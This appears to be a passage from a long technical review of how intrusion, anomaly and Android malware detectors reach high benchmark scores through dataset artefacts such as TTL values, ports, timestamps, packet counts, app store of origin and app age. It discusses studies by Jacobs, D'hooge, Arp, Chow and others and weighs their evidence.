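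Removing the TTL bits did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues deleted the most prominent features in turn and retrained the model each time. When only the TCP options remained, F1 was still 0.990. Two machines exchange these options when they open a connection, and different operating systems set them differently. Researchers have used nPrintML to identify operating systems from the same dataset, so the option bits probably let the model tell the attackers' machines from the others.

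The tree's rule for port scans came from data processing as well as from the staging of the attacks. In a port scan, an attacker sends connection requests to many ports (numbered entry points for different services) to find out which are open. The tree recognised a scan by a −1 in the second packet's options, which usually meant that there was no second packet. In the version of the data that nPrint's developers had published, most scans consisted of a single packet, although the original recordings contained more.

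To test nPrintML elsewhere, Jacobs and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of campus network traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They labelled it with Suricata, a widely used intrusion-detection system, and treated flows without an alert as benign.

| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
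| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

Most of the campus scans had a second packet. Attackers send it to reset the connection, so that their requests do not trigger the target's defence against floods of half-open connections. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that this packet prevented the model from recognising the scans.

The average F1 of 0.282 measures how well the model named the type of attack, so it understates how well the model detected attacks. The precision and recall figures imply that the model labelled about 1,650 flows as benign and about 1,630 as port scans. (Jacobs and colleagues write that it labelled only "a few samples" as port scans, which does not fit their table.) More than 1,100 of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows must have been labelled as port scans. A flood often consists of one-packet connections, so the missing-packet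 rule may have caught these flows by accident. Altogether, the model labelled about 79% of the attack flows and 19% of the benign ones as some kind of attack.

That result is better than guessing, but a false-positive rate of 19% would overwhelm any operator. The labels are imperfect, since Suricata may have missed some attacks, which would then be labeled benign. But a few wrong labels wouldn't explain such a large drop from an F1 of 0.999. The test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the TTL bits, because campus traffic differs from the simulation in many ways.

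### Destination port as a stand-in for the attack

The top branches of the Heartbleed tree contained another shortcut. After removing the Heartbleed flows, the tree used port numbers to recognise password guessing against two services, FTP (port 21) and SSH (port 22). Most researchers delete IP addresses before training, but many keep the destination port, usually without giving a reason. Those who explain the choice tend to argue that some attacks target particular services.

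D'hooge and colleagues tested how much the port reveals by training random forests on that feature alone. They merged the attacks into one class, balanced it against the benign class and repeated each experiment ten times. On CIC-IDS-2017 the averages, in per cent, were:

| Attacks in the test | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 99.6 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Port scan | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
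| Botnet | 97.4 | 95.9 | 99.1 |
| DDoS | 95.5 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Web attacks | 95.0 | 90.9 | 100 |
| Denial of service | 94.5 | 90.0 | 100 |
| All attacks together | 91.8 | 86.6 | 99.1 |

The simulated users used only a few services, while a port scan touches many ports, so an unusual port indicated a scan. Other attacks concentrated on one service that made up only a small part of the benign traffic. The shortcut was weaker where attacks and users shared a port. In CIC-DoS2017, a related dataset, the attacks targeted web servers that the simulated users also visited, and accuracy fell to 71.6%.

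Results on other datasets suggest that the clue is fragile. NSL-KDD has no port feature but records the service, which conveys much the same information. The service alone gave 90.0% accuracy when D'hooge and colleagues split the data at random, but only 75.4% on the official test set, which includes attacks on other services. On the official split of UNSW-NB15, it gave 56.7%, little better than guessing.

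D'hooge and colleagues concede that the port could in theory help find service-specific attacks, but they argue that the creators of a dataset can't make it useful. If every port has the same mix of attacks and benign traffic, the feature carries no information, and otherwise it reveals how the attacks were staged. D'hooge and colleagues therefore recommend leaving it out of both models and datasets. This is sound advice for data in which nobody has matched the ports to those of a real network, but it goes slightly too far for deployed systems, where an operator may have good reason to treat a connection to an unused service as suspicious.

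The experiment shows that the shortcut is available, but not that every published model with access to it depends on it. Accuracy on balanced classes also overstates how well the port rule works. The rule wrongly flagged about 15% of the leftover benign flows, so with one attack for every 100 benign flows, only about 6% of its alarms would be real. A detector that reaches an F1 of 0.99 on unbalanced data must therefore be using something else as well, although that may be another artefact.

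Across the ten datasets that D'hooge and colleagues studied, a model that used only the sender's address was often perfect. The source port, which the operating system picks for each connection, gave between 60% and more than 90% accuracy, perhaps because operating systems draw from different ranges. The researchers' own Linux machine used ports 32768 to 60999, and their Windows machine used 1025 to 65535. Deleting these columns is not always enough, because some published systems had used them to compute new features, such as statistics for each IP address.

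### Labels that follow addresses and times

According to D'hooge and colleagues, the creators of intrusion datasets typically assign each machine a strict role, record exactly when each attack ran, and use both to label the traffic. A model that can see addresses and timestamps may simply learn this labelling rule. Time features alone gave at least 85% accuracy on nearly all the datasets D'hooge and colleagues tested.

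Such a rule can also mislabel traffic, for example if it counts everything the attacker's machine sent during an attack as part of it. Engelen and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2022) audited CIC-IDS-2017, and the second team also examined its successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Roy and Minu report that these audits found systematic errors in how the data were constructed, and labels that depended on attackers' addresses and recording times. FKIE-CAD's *CSE CIC IDS2018*, an entry in a catalogue of security datasets, warns that the successor's labelling logic is not transparently documented and that simulation artefacts make some attacks artificially easy to detect.

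Researchers can remove processing errors by relabeling flows or rebuilding them from the original packets. But any corrected version made from the 2017 recordings still contains attacks from four machines outside the network, with the TTL values and TCP options those machines produced.

### The same faults in a 2026 dataset

Roy and Minu's September 2026 study suggests that faults like those in the older CIC-IDS-2017 dataset are still typical. They examined CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a new dataset of attacks on Internet of Things (IoT) devices such as networked sensors. It has 3,617,388 flows, of which 849,395 are purely benign background traffic and the rest come from 126 captures.

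Roy and Minu first audited the data and found that, in six of the seven attack categories, a single machine had sent 99.5% of the attack flows. The exception was ARP spoofing, whose flows appear to come from many devices because the attacker poses as other devices on the local network to intercept their traffic. The dataset's creators had also recorded each category in a separate time period.

They then trained four kinds of model on four sets of features. They put each whole capture in either the training set or the test set, and ran every experiment on three random splits. The table gives the average F1 of the attack and benign classes, in per cent, with the standard deviation across the three runs. "Flow behavior" means 55 features such as packet sizes, timing and traffic volume.

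| Model | All features except timestamps | The same without host identifiers | Flow behavior only | Flow behavior and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
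| Linear classifier | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

Timestamps had the clearest effect, raising LightGBM's recall for ARP spoofing from 35.7% to 99.5%. LightGBM's decision trees can divide the calendar into intervals and learn which attack belongs to each. A linear classifier gained nothing from timestamps because it can only learn that later traffic is more or less suspicious. Placing each capture entirely in the training or test set, a stricter rule than doing so for each flow, did not prevent this shortcut, because the test captures for each attack came from the same period as the training captures.

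Removing host identifiers hardly changed any score, despite what the audit would suggest, probably because other fields contained the same information. Scores rose when Roy and Minu also removed ports and application details, and they conclude that these fields had caused the models to overfit to the test network. The direction of the change is plausible, but a gain of about four points is weak evidence when it comes from three runs with standard deviations of six to eight points.

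They also argue that the models had detected DNS beaconing by memorising the attacker's address. In this attack, an infected device hides regular signals to its controller among ordinary domain-name lookups. Three of the models found 27.8% of it when given all features except timestamps, and none found any when given only flow behaviour. But the flow-only features also left out ports and application details, so the comparison doesn't show that removing the address caused the drop. One might also expect a model that had memorised the address of a machine responsible for nearly all the attacks to find more than 28% of them. The safer conclusion is that single-flow statistics were not enough to reveal this attack.

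Roy and Minu also tried the more common method of splitting individual flows at random, using LightGBM alone. With host identifiers removed, recall rose from 79.7% to 93.7% because the random split leaked flows from the same capture into both the training and test sets. The combined F1 stayed the same for those features and fell from 92.6% to 88.7% for flow behavior, as false alarms increased.

### Whether flawed data can still compare methods

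One defence of these datasets is that they were meant for comparing methods, not for predicting performance in the field. On this view, if every method faces the same artefacts, the better method should still score higher. Mahoney and Chan kept using the DARPA attacks despite their faults because results from private data are hard for others to check.

Their experiments partly support this defence. They tested four anomaly detectors of their own, first on the simulated traffic alone and then with real traffic mixed in, allowing 100 false alarms each time. They also judged a detection plausible if the feature responsible had some connection to the attack.

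| Detector | Detected in simulated traffic (plausible) | Detected in mixed traffic (plausible) |
|---|---|---|
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| PHAD | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |

The detectors rank in the same order in both columns, although they lost between half and three-quarters of their detections and the gaps between them are much smaller. NETAD's lead over LERAD fell from 41 attacks to 11, or from 12 to 2 when only plausible detections are counted. The real traffic came from a single server, and Mahoney and Chan call their criteria for plausibility somewhat subjective.

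Roy and Minu's results suggest the opposite. With all features except timestamps, the linear classifier had the highest average of the four models. With flow behavior alone, it had the lowest, and the other three were within 0.04 points of one another. Adding timestamps put LightGBM 15 points ahead of the neural network. Scores varied too widely for the smaller differences to be reliable, but LightGBM's lead with timestamps reflects its ability to learn a recording schedule.

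The defence also depends on competing methods receiving the same inputs. D'hooge and colleagues list dozens of published uses of these datasets that kept at least one revealing field. Some kept only the destination port, while others kept every address, port and timestamp. A new method can therefore appear to beat an older one because its developers deleted fewer of these fields.

Researchers also often use the scores for more than comparing detectors. The campus test of nPrintML contradicts the conclusion that a detector with an F1 of 0.999 is nearly ready for use. It is less certain how common such failures are, because Jacobs and colleagues could study only models with public code and data, and they state that their cases do not represent the field. They tested no commercial products.

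## An anomaly detector outscored by a packet count

The detectors tested on CIC-IDS-2017 trained on labelled attacks, so they could learn artefacts in the attack traffic. An anomaly detector that trains only on normal traffic has no attack labels to connect with an address or a port. Its score can still be misleading, because the attack researchers test it on may stand out from normal traffic far more than a real one would. Two teams found this problem in a test of Kitsune, a network anomaly detector built from neural networks.

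### How Kitsune scores a packet

Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, designed the detector to run on cheap routers. For each packet, it computes 115 statistics about recent traffic from the same sender and between the same two machines. These are 23 measures, such as average packet size, number of packets and the delay between them, each taken over five time windows from 100 milliseconds to one minute. Older packets fade out gradually. The packet count w, for example, changes with each new packet as

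w ← 2^(−λΔt) · w + 1,

where Δt is the time in seconds since the previous packet and λ sets the speed of fading, from 5 for the shortest window to 0.01 for the longest.

The statistics then go to a set of *autoencoders*, neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input. Each has a middle layer smaller than its input, so it cannot simply copy the numbers and learns the regularities in normal traffic instead. Kitsune puts statistics that rise and fall together into groups and trains one autoencoder on each group. The error for a group of n statistics is the root-mean-square error,

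RMSE = √((1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²),

where xᵢ is the true value and x̂ᵢ the reconstruction. A final autoencoder takes these errors as its input, and its own RMSE is the alarm score. Traffic unlike the training traffic reconstructs badly and scores high. The simplest threshold is the highest score that occurred during training.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks, comparing it with four other learning methods and with Suricata, loaded with 13,465 rules for known threats. All four learning methods received the same 115 statistics, so the comparison could not show whether one statistic would have been enough.

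### The Mirai recording

One of the nine tests used Mirai, malware that takes over Internet of Things devices. Mirsky and colleagues infected a security camera with a real sample of Mirai on a Wi-Fi network of nine Internet of Things devices and three PCs. The attack starts 70 to 74 minutes into the 119-minute recording; accounts differ on the exact time.

Jacobs and colleagues count about 120,000 packets in the first 70 minutes and 640,000 in the rest, or 29 packets per second before the attack and 213 during it. Much of the increase came from ARP requests, which a device sends to find the machine that holds a given address on the local network. The infected camera sent them to look for more victims. The network was also unusually quiet before the attack. In Mirsky and colleagues' other test network, a single surveillance camera normally sent 195 to 350 packets per second, about as many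 as this whole network sent under attack.

### One number and two limits

Arp and colleagues tested how far the packet rate alone would go. They counted the packets in a sliding 10-second window and applied the *boxplot method*, a textbook way of finding outliers. From clean traffic they took the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which bound the middle half of the counts, and the distance between them, the interquartile range (IQR). The limits are

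τ_low = Q₁ − 1.5 · IQR and τ_high = Q₃ + 1.5 · IQR.

If a window's count falls outside these limits, the method marks its packets as malicious.

| Detector | AUC | True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.001 | True-positive rate with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Boxplot on packet count | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

At a false-positive rate of 0.001, Kitsune missed 11.8% of the attack packets and the packet count missed 0.4%. This difference would hardly matter to an operator, since a detector that flags 88% of the packets in a flood has certainly raised the alarm. More importantly, a single number detected the flood as well as 115 statistics and 13 autoencoders did, with a fraction of the computation. A high score on this recording is therefore no evidence that the more complex detector is worth having.

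The labels may also account for much of the gap. Arp and colleagues noticed that all benign activity seems to stop when the attack starts, and they suspect that somebody merged separate observations. Jacobs and colleagues describe the same stretch as a mix of benign and attack traffic, so a simpler explanation may be that every packet after the start is labelled as an attack, whoever sent it. If normal traffic continued at 29 packets per second, it would make up 12% to 13% of the packets in that stretch, close to the share that Kitsune missed. Kitsune scores each packet by its sender's recent behaviour, so it may have been right to pass many of these packets. A window count flags everything in a busy period, so it would score well on such labels. Neither team checked this explanation, and the similar percentages could be a coincidence.

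### Spacing out the attack packets

To find out whether Kitsune itself relied on volume, Jacobs and colleagues extracted a surrogate tree from it. The tree reproduced Kitsune's alarm scores with a fidelity of 0.99, or 0.94 after they cut it down to its main branches. (For numerical scores like these, fidelity is R², the share of the variation that the tree explains.)

Both tests in the small tree used packet counts for a single sender. The first was whether the one-minute count was above about 2,700, and the second was whether the 1.5-second count was above 139. For a device that sends r packets per second, the fading count settles at about r / (λ ln 2), so the one-minute limit corresponds to a steady 19 packets per second and the 1.5-second limit to about 96. The tree had learned much the same rule as the boxplot, applied to each device separately.

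To check the tree, Jacobs and colleagues spaced out the ARP requests to keep traffic below a limit. They made three versions of the recording, with limits drawn at random from 10 to 50, 30 to 70 and 50 to 90 packets per second. Kitsune's alarm scores fell with the volume of the attack, until they were in the range for benign traffic.

That range was wide. The highest score for benign traffic in the original recording was about 6.9, against a maximum of 14 for the attack, while the tree's lowest branch predicted a score of only 0.018. A slowed attack could therefore score well above typical normal traffic and still fall below a threshold set to avoid every false alarm. The tampering also gave some benign packets very high scores. Jacobs and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect that moving the attack packets changed the statistics for the traffic around them. Spacing out packets changes the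 delays between them as well as their number, so the experiment does not show that volume caused the whole fall, but together with the tree it makes volume the most likely explanation.

### When volume is a fair clue

Traffic volume has a real connection to the attack, unlike the position of an Ethernet header or the attacker's operating system. A device sends many packets when it floods a server or scans for victims as fast as it can. Jacobs and colleagues therefore class Kitsune's fault as vulnerability to out-of-distribution samples, and reserve the term "shortcut" for cases like the VPN detector. A packet-rate alarm is a sensible defence against floods. It can miss an infection that spreads slowly, although an attacker who slows down also takes longer to find new victims.

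Arp and colleagues do not claim that the boxplot method would catch Mirai in the wild, where the infection would probably be a tiny part of the traffic. Neither team concludes that Kitsune fails on other attacks. Some of the other eight attacks in the original evaluation involve no flood. In one, Mirsky and colleagues spliced a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, into a network cable to intercept traffic, which changes packet timing more than packet numbers. Kitsune detected this wiretap better than one of the methods that could process the data more than once. A packet count might detect it poorly, but Arp and colleagues ran theirs only on the Mirai recording.

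### One comparison per feature

A single recording could be unrepresentative. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, tested minimal classifiers on 17 datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malware, but not on Kitsune's Mirai recording. Their method, OneR, makes one comparison, such as "is the largest packet above this size?" They trained one such rule for every feature, and also combined all the rules that did better than chance by averaging their outputs. These rules learn from labelled attacks, an advantage Kitsune did not have.

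The researchers first deleted duplicate samples. For most of the intrusion datasets, they also deleted the revealing fields they had identified in earlier work. The table gives the AUC of the combined rules on some of the datasets.

| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017, corrected version, DDoS attacks | 0.999 |
| USB-IDS-1, denial of service | 0.997 |
| CIC-MalMem2022, malware in memory dumps | 0.996 |
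| NSL-KDD | 0.929 |
| Three CIC datasets pooled, DDoS attacks | 0.842 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.776 |
| CTU-13 and CIDDS-001 | 0.5 |

On USB-IDS-1, a rule with a single comparison scored 0.999. The rule used the initial TCP window size, which depends largely on the sender's operating system and software, so it may be identifying the attacking machine. D'hooge and colleagues had removed such fields from other datasets, but not from USB-IDS-1.

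The researchers blame a lack of variety in the data. The DDoS results support this explanation, since AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.842 and precision from 0.995 to 0.655 when the researchers pooled recordings from three datasets. But they also cleaned the pooled data more strictly, which left 58 features instead of 77, so variety explains only part of the drop.

Two of their conclusions go beyond the experiment. They write that new detectors do not outperform simpler models on these datasets, but they ran only OneR and relied on published scores for everything else. They also say that no method, however sophisticated, could do well on CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, because benign and malicious flows have overlapping values for every feature. But two classes that overlap on every feature can still be separable when a model considers several features together. The results support the narrower conclusion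 that, on several popular datasets, one-comparison rules score so high that a better method could barely outscore them.

### System logs and provenance graphs

Similar comparisons exist for detectors that monitor activity inside a computer, but the evidence for system logs is thin. In *TriCalRAG* (2026), which concerns faults in IT operations, the older neural network DeepLog had an F1 of 0.698, against 0.560 and 0.644 for two language models. But half of DeepLog's test cases were anomalies, so flagging every case would give an F1 of 0.667. The test sets also differed, with 120 incidents for DeepLog and 600 per run for the language models. DeepLog had first scored 0.913, before the researchers noticed that its test included normal sequences from its training data. In *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025), by contrast, two deep-learning methods, one of them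 DeepLog, did better than three traditional ones, which missed most of the anomalies that depended on context.

The evidence is stronger for detectors that use *provenance graphs*, which record how processes, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (Bilot, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented eight of these detectors and judged them impractical to deploy, despite their near-perfect published results. The paper's lightweight detector, Velox, matched or beat more complex systems on many datasets.

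*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned detectors, including Velox and the paper's own model, Theseus, with a baseline that has no learned model. The baseline is an allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not appear in the training data. The comparison uses four datasets from one DARPA exercise. The alarm threshold for the learned detectors was the highest score among benign validation data.

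| Dataset | F1 of the allowlist | Best F1 of a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 0.006 | 0.000 (all four) |
| Trace | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| Theia | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The allowlist scored highest on every dataset, but most of its scores were very poor. On Cadets, its precision and F1 imply that it found about 1% of the attack processes. This may be partly because the recordings contain little for any model to learn from. In FiveDirections, for example, only 3.1% of processes have a recorded command line. On Theia, which has the most complete records, Theseus came close to the allowlist's score and raised far fewer false alarms.

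The ranking also depends on the strict threshold. When Guerra and colleagues lowered it to 0.6 times its original value on Theia, Theseus reached an F1 of 0.623 and still had fewer false alarms than the allowlist. Velox also overtook the allowlist on Trace at a lower threshold, with an F1 of 0.162, but its false-positive rate was then about nine times as high. An operator could not have picked these thresholds in advance, because the improvement is visible only on the test data. An attacker who uses only programs already on the machine never triggers the allowlist, so Guerra and colleagues offer it as a check on datasets, not as a defence.

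## Android malware detectors that learned which store an app came from

Android malware researchers rarely need to stage attacks because they can collect real malicious apps, but they still have to choose where to get their samples. Most of their harmless apps come from Google Play and much of their malware comes from elsewhere, so a detector can score well by recognising which store an app came from.

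### From an app to a list of features

An Android app contains program code and a manifest, a file that declares what the app needs. Drebin, a 2014 detector that shares its name with the dataset mentioned earlier, reads both without running the app. *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) describes Drebin's eight groups of features. Four come from the manifest: hardware such as the camera, requested permissions such as sending text messages, the app's components, and the system events it responds to, such as the phone starting up. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted functions, calls that look suspicious, permissions the code uses, and network addresses.

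Each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if not. The list can be very long. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, extracted 9.69 million distinct features from a collection of about a million apps and kept the 4,561 that varied enough to be useful. Drebin's model, a linear support vector machine, gives every feature a weight wᵢ and computes

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b,

where xᵢ is the feature's value and b a constant. It flags the app if the score is above zero. The product wᵢxᵢ is the feature's contribution to the decision, so the model comes with its own attribution method.

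*From Signals to Behaviors* (2026) criticises features like these for only approximating what an app does. These features can also indicate where the app was published. An address in the code counts as a feature whether the app sends stolen data there or opens a store page.

The labels usually come from the antivirus scanners on VirusTotal. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) uses a common rule that labels an app with no detections as harmless and one with four or more as malware, and discards the apps in between. The rule therefore determines which apps enter the dataset as well as their labels.

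### What a stricter threshold does to the sample

Many researchers take their apps from AndroZoo, a collection maintained at the University of Luxembourg. According to *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies* (2026), its records include the number of VirusTotal scanners that flag an app and the stores where AndroZoo found it. Arp and colleagues used this information to measure how the required number of detections affects the mix of sources. An app picked at random with no detection requirement had about an 80% chance of coming from Google Play. If they required at least 10 detections, it had a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese store. A researcher who selects only clean apps and widely detected ones therefore unintentionally gets two classes that come largely from different stores.

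*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in AndroZoo and in two datasets from leading security conferences. An app can be in several stores, so the shares can overlap.

| Collection | Harmless apps found on Google Play | Malware found on Google Play | Largest other source of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo | 94.9% | 29.5% | Anzhi, a Chinese store (29.3%) |
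| APIGraph | 99.99% | 10.1% | VirusShare, a malware collection (81.9%) |
| Transcendent | 95.3% | 49.3% | Anzhi (37.6%) |

### The same harmless apps with two sets of malware

Arp and colleagues then measured how much the difference in source helps a detector. They made two datasets, each combining the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps. The malicious apps came from two Chinese stores, Anzhi and AppChina, in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. At least 10 scanners had flagged each malicious app. They trained and tested two linear support vector machines on each dataset, one with Drebin's features and one with those of Opseqs, a detector that uses sequences of program instructions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

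| Features | Source of malware | Accuracy | Recall | Missed per 1,000 malicious apps | False alarms per 10,000 harmless apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese stores | 0.994 | 0.964 | 36 | 32 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.846 | 154 | 64 |
| Opseqs | Chinese stores | 0.972 | 0.883 | 117 | 191 |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.734 | 266 | 295 |

Relative to its starting value, recall fell by 12% for Drebin and 17% for Opseqs, while accuracy fell by only 1.4% and 2.5%. Accuracy hardly moved because ten of every eleven apps were harmless:

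accuracy = (1 × recall + 10 × share of harmless apps passed) / 11.

When Drebin's recall falls by 11.8 percentage points, its accuracy falls by about one point, even though it misses four times as much malware. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 91% accurate.

The address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app. Developers often link to their own store page, for example to ask for a rating, and an app made for a Chinese store has little reason to link to Google's. The address has no bearing on whether the app is safe. Arp and colleagues first wrote that this feature indicated that the classifier had learned to distinguish apps by origin, but in their 2024 version they wrote only that it suggested this. The milder wording is better because one prominent feature does not show how much the whole score depends on origin.

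An attacker could easily add the address to a malicious app, and in a linear model this would lower the score by the same amount whatever else the app contained. Arp and colleagues did not test whether that would be enough to evade detection.

Recall may also have fallen because malware that got into Google Play had to pass Google's checks, which could make it harder to recognise. The researchers trained a new model for each dataset, so their comparison cannot separate this effect from the loss of a shortcut.

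### Reversing the stores

Chow and colleagues ran a test that can distinguish the two. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from other stores. They trained five detectors on various combinations of these apps, always with equal numbers of harmless and malicious ones, and tested them on 4,500 harmless and 500 malicious apps. The table shows F1, averaged over three samples, for Drebin and HCC, a neural network that also learns from malware family labels.

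| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| All from other stores | All from other stores | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| All from Google Play | All from other stores | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malware from other stores | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Harmless from other stores, malware from Google Play | Same arrangement | 0.829 | 0.910 |
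| Harmless from Google Play, malware from other stores | Reverse arrangement | 0.082 | 0.076 |

Both detectors did better whenever the malware and the benign apps came from different places, whichever of the two came from Google Play. Malware from other stores being easier to detect would not alone explain this, because taking the malware from Google Play instead should then have lowered the score.

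The last row is stronger evidence that the detectors learned which store an app came from. After the reversal, all five had F1 scores between 0.06 and 0.08, while flagging every app would give 0.18. Other differences between stores can also lower scores, as in the third row, where a detector that had no store signal to learn from still did badly in unfamiliar stores. But unfamiliar apps alone should push a detector's score towards that of guessing, not well below it.

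These results also show that a comparison like Arp and colleagues' can reveal little about the size of the problem. Drebin's F1 score fell by 0.12 when Chow and colleagues took all the apps from Google Play, and by 0.82 when they swapped the stores that the malware and the benign apps came from. A retrained model can find other features to use, so the first figure understates how much the original model depended on the store.

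### App age as a second clue

Old malware collections stay available for years, and new harmless apps are easy to download. Liu and colleagues list six studies that combined malware from older collections with mostly newer apps from Google Play and reported scores of 0.96 or more. In these studies, a detector could predict an app's label from either its source or its age.

To isolate the effect of age, Liu and colleagues drew 33,000 malicious and 132,000 harmless apps from AndroZoo, covering 2010 to 2020, and built balanced datasets from different periods. Drebin's accuracy was 92.4% when both classes covered all the years. It rose to 99.3% when the malware dated from 2010–2012 and the harmless apps from 2018–2020. When they tested that model on new malware and old harmless apps, its accuracy was 14%, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained on new malware and old harmless apps was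 9% accurate when they swapped the periods for testing.

Each version of Android adds functions and retires others, so the functions an app uses can indicate its age. A component for showing Google's advertisements, introduced in 2013, counted as a sign of whichever class was newer, malware or harmless apps. The function getDeviceId, which returns a phone's unique identifier, was among the strongest signs of malware when the malware was older. Google had discouraged its use from 2017, and when the malware was newer, the function pointed weakly towards harmless apps. An analyst might well accept getDeviceId as a sign of malware, since spyware has a use for such an identifier, but the signal can reflect an app's age instead.

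### TESSERACT's three constraints

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules to keep app dates from distorting such tests. Every training app must be older than every test app. Within each test period, harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates, and the same should hold for training. The test set must also contain a realistic share of malware. They set this share at about 10%, based on estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

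They applied the rules to 129,728 AndroZoo apps from 2014 to 2016. The table gives F1 scores for Drebin and for MaMaDroid, which models the order in which an app calls Android's functions. Malware made up 10% of both the training and test apps throughout.

| Choice of apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation (random splits, all dates mixed) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
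| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Most of the drop from the first row to the last is probably due to concept drift, because random splits put members of almost every malware family into the training set. Comparing the second row with the last comes closer to testing the age shortcut. In both, the test malware was newer than the training malware, but in the second row the detectors could also use age to tell the classes apart, and MaMaDroid scored twice as high. The two rows necessarily use some different months, so the gap is only a rough measure of the shortcut's effect.

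For tests that run over many months, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced *area under time* (AUT), the average height of the performance curve:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(xₖ₊₁) + f(xₖ)]/2, for k = 1 to N − 1,

where f(xₖ) is a measure such as F1 in month k and N is the number of months. Over 24 months, AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. Going by the best published scores, MaMaDroid had looked like the strongest of the three.

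These rules do not remove the store signal. The APIGraph and Transcendent datasets both follow them and overlap from 2014 to 2018, yet Drebin's average AUT over those years was 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent. Chow and colleagues suspect several causes, including the near-total separation of sources in APIGraph. The rules also depend on correct dates. Some dates in AndroZoo are placeholders, such as 1 January 1980, and Android's development tools have removed the build date by default since 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues used only apps dated up to 2016 and checked 25,000 of the dates against VirusTotal.

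### Whether newer research has the same problem

Chow and colleagues identified 42 datasets in a review of 527 papers. More than half of the datasets mixed apps from different sources, and 40 broke at least three of the review's five recommendations. Mixing sources does harm only if the mix differs between malware and benign apps, so some of the mixed datasets may not contain a store shortcut. *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* (2025) found that the Drebin dataset, with malware from 2010 to 2012, was still the most used benchmark, appearing in 39 papers. Arp and colleagues had found a similar source bias in Drebin.

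Most other recent studies test age alone. Haque and colleagues trained four models on apps from 2013 and 2014. F1 was 95% to 97% on held-out months from those years but averaged 42% to 48% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The models missed 64% to 70% of the later malware, while their false-positive rates stayed below 2%. This looks more like drift than an age shortcut, because the researchers tried to preserve the monthly distribution of both classes, so the models had little age difference between malware and benign apps to learn from. They did not match the stores, however, so changes in the mix of sources may have contributed.

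*Moirae* (2026) and *MARD* (2026) both tested CL-Malware, a detector designed to keep up with change, on apps from 2021. *Moirae* reported an accuracy of 61.5%, and *MARD* reported 71.4%. Both papers were comparing CL-Malware with their own systems. The ten-point gap for the same detector and year suggests that the choice of apps still matters a great deal, but neither result shows whether the detector used an app's store to classify it.

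### When the store is a fair clue

Some stores do carry more malware than others, and a security product may reasonably take that into account. Bayes' rule separates this knowledge from what the app itself reveals:

odds(malware | app, store) = odds(malware | store) × P(app | malware, store) / P(app | harmless, store).

The odds that an app from a given store is malware are a legitimate risk signal if they reflect what users of that store install, but in a research dataset they reflect how researchers collected the apps. In Arp and colleagues' first dataset, for example, none of the apps from Google Play were malware, and all of the apps from the Chinese stores were.

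A company screening submissions to its own store gains nothing from the first factor because it is the same for every app. An antivirus program on a phone could use it, but should identify the store from the phone's installation record, because a malware author controls the addresses inside the app. The program would also need strong evidence from the second factor to catch malware in a trusted store, and nearly 30% of the malware in AndroZoo was on Google Play. None of these studies tested a commercial scanner, so they do not show how such products weigh the two factors.

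## Windows malware detectors that relied on headers, padding and added text

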